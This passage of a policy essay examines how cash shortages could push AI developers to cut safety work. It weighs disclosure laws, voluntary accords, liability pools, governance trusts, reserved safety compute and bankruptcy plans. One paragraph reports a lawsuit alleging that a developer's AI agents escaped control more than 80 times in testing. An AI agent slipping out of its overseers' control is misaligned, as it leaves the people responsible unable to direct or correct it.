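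California relies more on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, gives large developers four main duties. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), they must publish a framework for managing risk, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

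Each developer writes its own framework under SB 53, so a developer short of money can lower its standards as long as it says so publicly. The maximum penalty is also small. Legislators cut it from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A delay of less than two hours would cost the same $50 billion company $1 million.

A stronger federal law is possible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous releases. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weakened version could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

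For the moment, the main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines that the companies accepted in December:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
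| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

An internal team and an outside auditor would make it harder for managers to quietly drop safety work, the kind of cut that market pressure encourages. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

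A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. The accord's signatories could copy this by paying into a shared fund and letting someone else choose the auditors.

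### Lawsuits, insurance and money set aside

Liability for harm gives a company a reason to keep its precautions, unless it is too poor to pay for the harm or expects to fail before it has to. California's AI safety law does little to strengthen this incentive. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up liability provisions to get the law passed.

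Officials therefore have to rely on more general laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, using laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies, put growth first, and admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. A case like this can take years, so it may not worry a manager who has to pay a supplier next month.

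Nuclear power has a more reliable arrangement. American law requires the owner of a nuclear plant to carry about $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together these would provide more than $15 billion, even if the plant's owner went bankrupt. The arrangement also gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute that inspects all their plants. But the law also caps the owners' liability at that $15 billion or so, which gives them less reason to prevent an accident that would do $100 billion of harm.

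AI developers could form a similar pool, but it would be fragile with so few members. If six companies each promised $10 billion and a slump left two of them unable to pay, a third of the money would be missing at a time when an accident might be more likely. Ordinary insurance has limits too. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance could still pay for smaller accidents, such as an AI agent damaging another company's computers. Insurers would then want to inspect developers' security, but they would find it much harder to judge the quality of their alignment research.

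An AI developer could also set aside money for safety work before cash runs short, as nuclear reactor owners must do for dismantling their plants. Reactor owners usually pay into a trust while the plant is still earning, and they can't spend the money on anything else, even if they later run short of cash. If a developer's safety computing cost $1.2 billion a year, setting aside two years' worth would take $2.4 billion, which Anthropic could easily afford now. No frontier developer appears to have done this.

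The comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate what it costs to dismantle a reactor, but nobody knows what it will cost to make a much more capable model safe. A trust fund could pay for researchers and their computing through a bad year, but it might be far too small.

### Who can overrule the shareholders?

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty helps directors defend themselves if a shareholder sues them for delaying a profitable model, but it doesn't require them to delay it. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake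 sue to enforce this duty, not the people whom an unsafe model might harm.

Anthropic has added two stronger protections. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders also hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote out the managers for spending too much on safety, but the founders could still decide that the company needs to grow faster.

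The trust may also be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied these arrangements with Idan Reiter, thinks this makes the trust more workable, because trustees who might lose their power will avoid extreme decisions. But they may also avoid safe decisions that would be very expensive, and the trust matters most for those decisions. Investors may now need the founders' agreement to end the trust, because of the founders' new voting share.

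OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more formal power. It appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions about safety. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Fried says that Altman chose them. He also expects that the company may ask state attorneys general to relax the foundation's control if it makes OpenAI's shares hard to sell at a good price.

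OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 but took him back after nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Directors who want to put safety first evidently need the support of the staff, whose shares lose value if the company does badly.

Fried and Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, independent directors kept the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of its Israeli seller, and Unilever responded by giving the seller permanent rights. Fried and Reiter conclude that directors who cost investors too much can harm their own cause. Their evidence comes from only three companies, and a dispute over an ice cream licence is a poor guide to safety testing, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 fits the same pattern.

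None of these arrangements reduces what a company owes. Suppose a developer must pay $80 billion a year for computing power, and its board pauses training of new models for three months. The developer still owes $20 billion for those months, though it might earn some of that back by using the chips to serve customers. A company with $130 billion in the bank can afford such a pause, but one waiting for investors' money may not be able to.

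Only cash reserves or the contracts themselves can protect a developer from its lenders and suppliers. A developer could ask for the right to postpone payments during a safety pause, or to rent unused chips to someone else. It could also refuse terms that put its other debts in default if it misses one payment. Suppliers would charge more for this flexibility, and they would want an outsider to confirm that the developer had paused for safety and not because it was short of money.

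| Arrangement | Does it protect safety from shareholders? | From lenders and suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Partly, because directors may put safety first but don't have to | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mostly, unless investors can still abolish it | No |
| Founders' 50.1 percent vote | From their votes, but not from a falling share price | No |
| OpenAI's foundation | On paper, though its directors also run the company's board | No |
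| Safety money in a trust | Yes, once the company has paid it in | Yes, if creditors can't claim it |
| Right to postpone payments during a safety pause | No | Yes, for as long as the contract allows |

### Reserved computing power and published budgets

A company can promise its safety researchers a fixed share of its computing power, so that a product team can't take it in a busy month. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent failed partly because nobody had defined how to calculate it. A better promise would give safety researchers a fixed share of all research computing each quarter, let an auditor check the figure, and require a board vote to go below it. This would protect research from small, quiet cuts, but it wouldn't stop the company from releasing a model too early.

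Publishing the share would discourage cuts that investors wouldn't otherwise see. Safety at American mines improved once the owners had to report their safety records to investors. Quarterly figures, rather than a figure for a single week like Anthropic's, would show whether the share fell when revenue did. They would also eventually give researchers the kind of data on safety spending that they have never had for airlines or factories.

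Companies could manipulate the figure by changing what they count as safety. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion of its $20 billion research computing budget on safety, or 6 percent. If it relabels $400 million of product testing as safety and cuts the same amount from alignment research, it can still report 6 percent even though spending on the original safety work has fallen by a third. Auditors could limit this by using one definition for every company and publishing separate figures for alignment research, testing, monitoring and security. They would still have to argue about how to count work that serves both safety and product development.

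Employees are more likely than outsiders to notice such a trick, which is one reason to protect those who report it. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but according to the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from this protection while amending the bill. This could matter more when money is short, because a company that freezes hiring may use contractors instead. Legislators also decided to keep assessments of models used only inside a company confidential, so the public and investors do not see the summaries that officials receive.

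Protected reporting works only if somebody acts on the report. Ed Pierson's warning at Boeing and the signs of trouble at Chalk's both reached people who could have acted. A regulator or independent director who receives a report directly is more likely to act on it than the manager who made the cuts.

### If a developer goes bankrupt

A failed developer would leave behind models that are valuable and dangerous. Its security staff might quit when their pay became uncertain. The people running the bankruptcy would normally look for the buyer who would pay creditors the most, and that buyer might have poor security or plan to remove the models' safeguards.

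Something similar happened in 2025, when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt while holding the DNA data of about 15 million customers. Many American states objected to a sale without the customers' consent. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business and promised to keep its privacy policies, but nobody had arranged this in advance.

Large banks already have to write plans, known as living wills, for their own failure. A developer's plan could specify who would guard its model weights, who would keep monitoring models customers still used, which buyers would be acceptable, and when to delete a model instead of selling it. The plan would also need money that creditors couldn't take. If security and monitoring cost $50 million a month, six months would require $300 million. SB 53's four main duties do not include such a plan.

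The plan would have to take effect before the company filed for bankruptcy, because airline service was worst in the months before a filing and improved afterwards. The plan's main weakness is that a court might not follow it, especially if it required deleting a model that was the creditors' most valuable asset. Legislators could address this by giving a regulator the power to block the sale.

### Would these protections cost too much?

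Complying with safety rules takes money and staff that a company might put to better use. A developer that has to satisfy three states, the EU and an auditor may assign its best safety researchers to paperwork. This is a good argument for shared reports and a single set of tests, but a weaker one against minimum standards, because a rule that applies to every developer makes it less likely that a careful one will fall behind its rivals.

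Closer inspection of troubled companies could also make their finances worse. If a regulator announced that a developer was in distress, investors might refuse to fund it, and the warning would come true. To avoid this, the regulator could keep its assessment confidential and inspect the developer more often. It would also need staff who understood company accounts, a skill the FAA's inspectors often lacked.

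The most difficult objection is that rules favour rich companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer that earns $500 million would spend 4 percent of its revenue on it, while one that earns $50 billion would spend only 0.04 percent. A requirement to hold large reserves would also suit Google. The lawyer Glassman explains that SB 53 deals with this by applying its strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

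That exemption spares small companies paperwork, but it may also exempt the developers most likely to cut safety. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it earns much revenue, and it may have only a few months of cash left when the model is ready to sell. Rules based on what a model can do would cover such a company. The government could then pay for a small developer's audits, or charge each developer according to the computing power it uses, so that a start-up meets the same standards as Google without paying as much.
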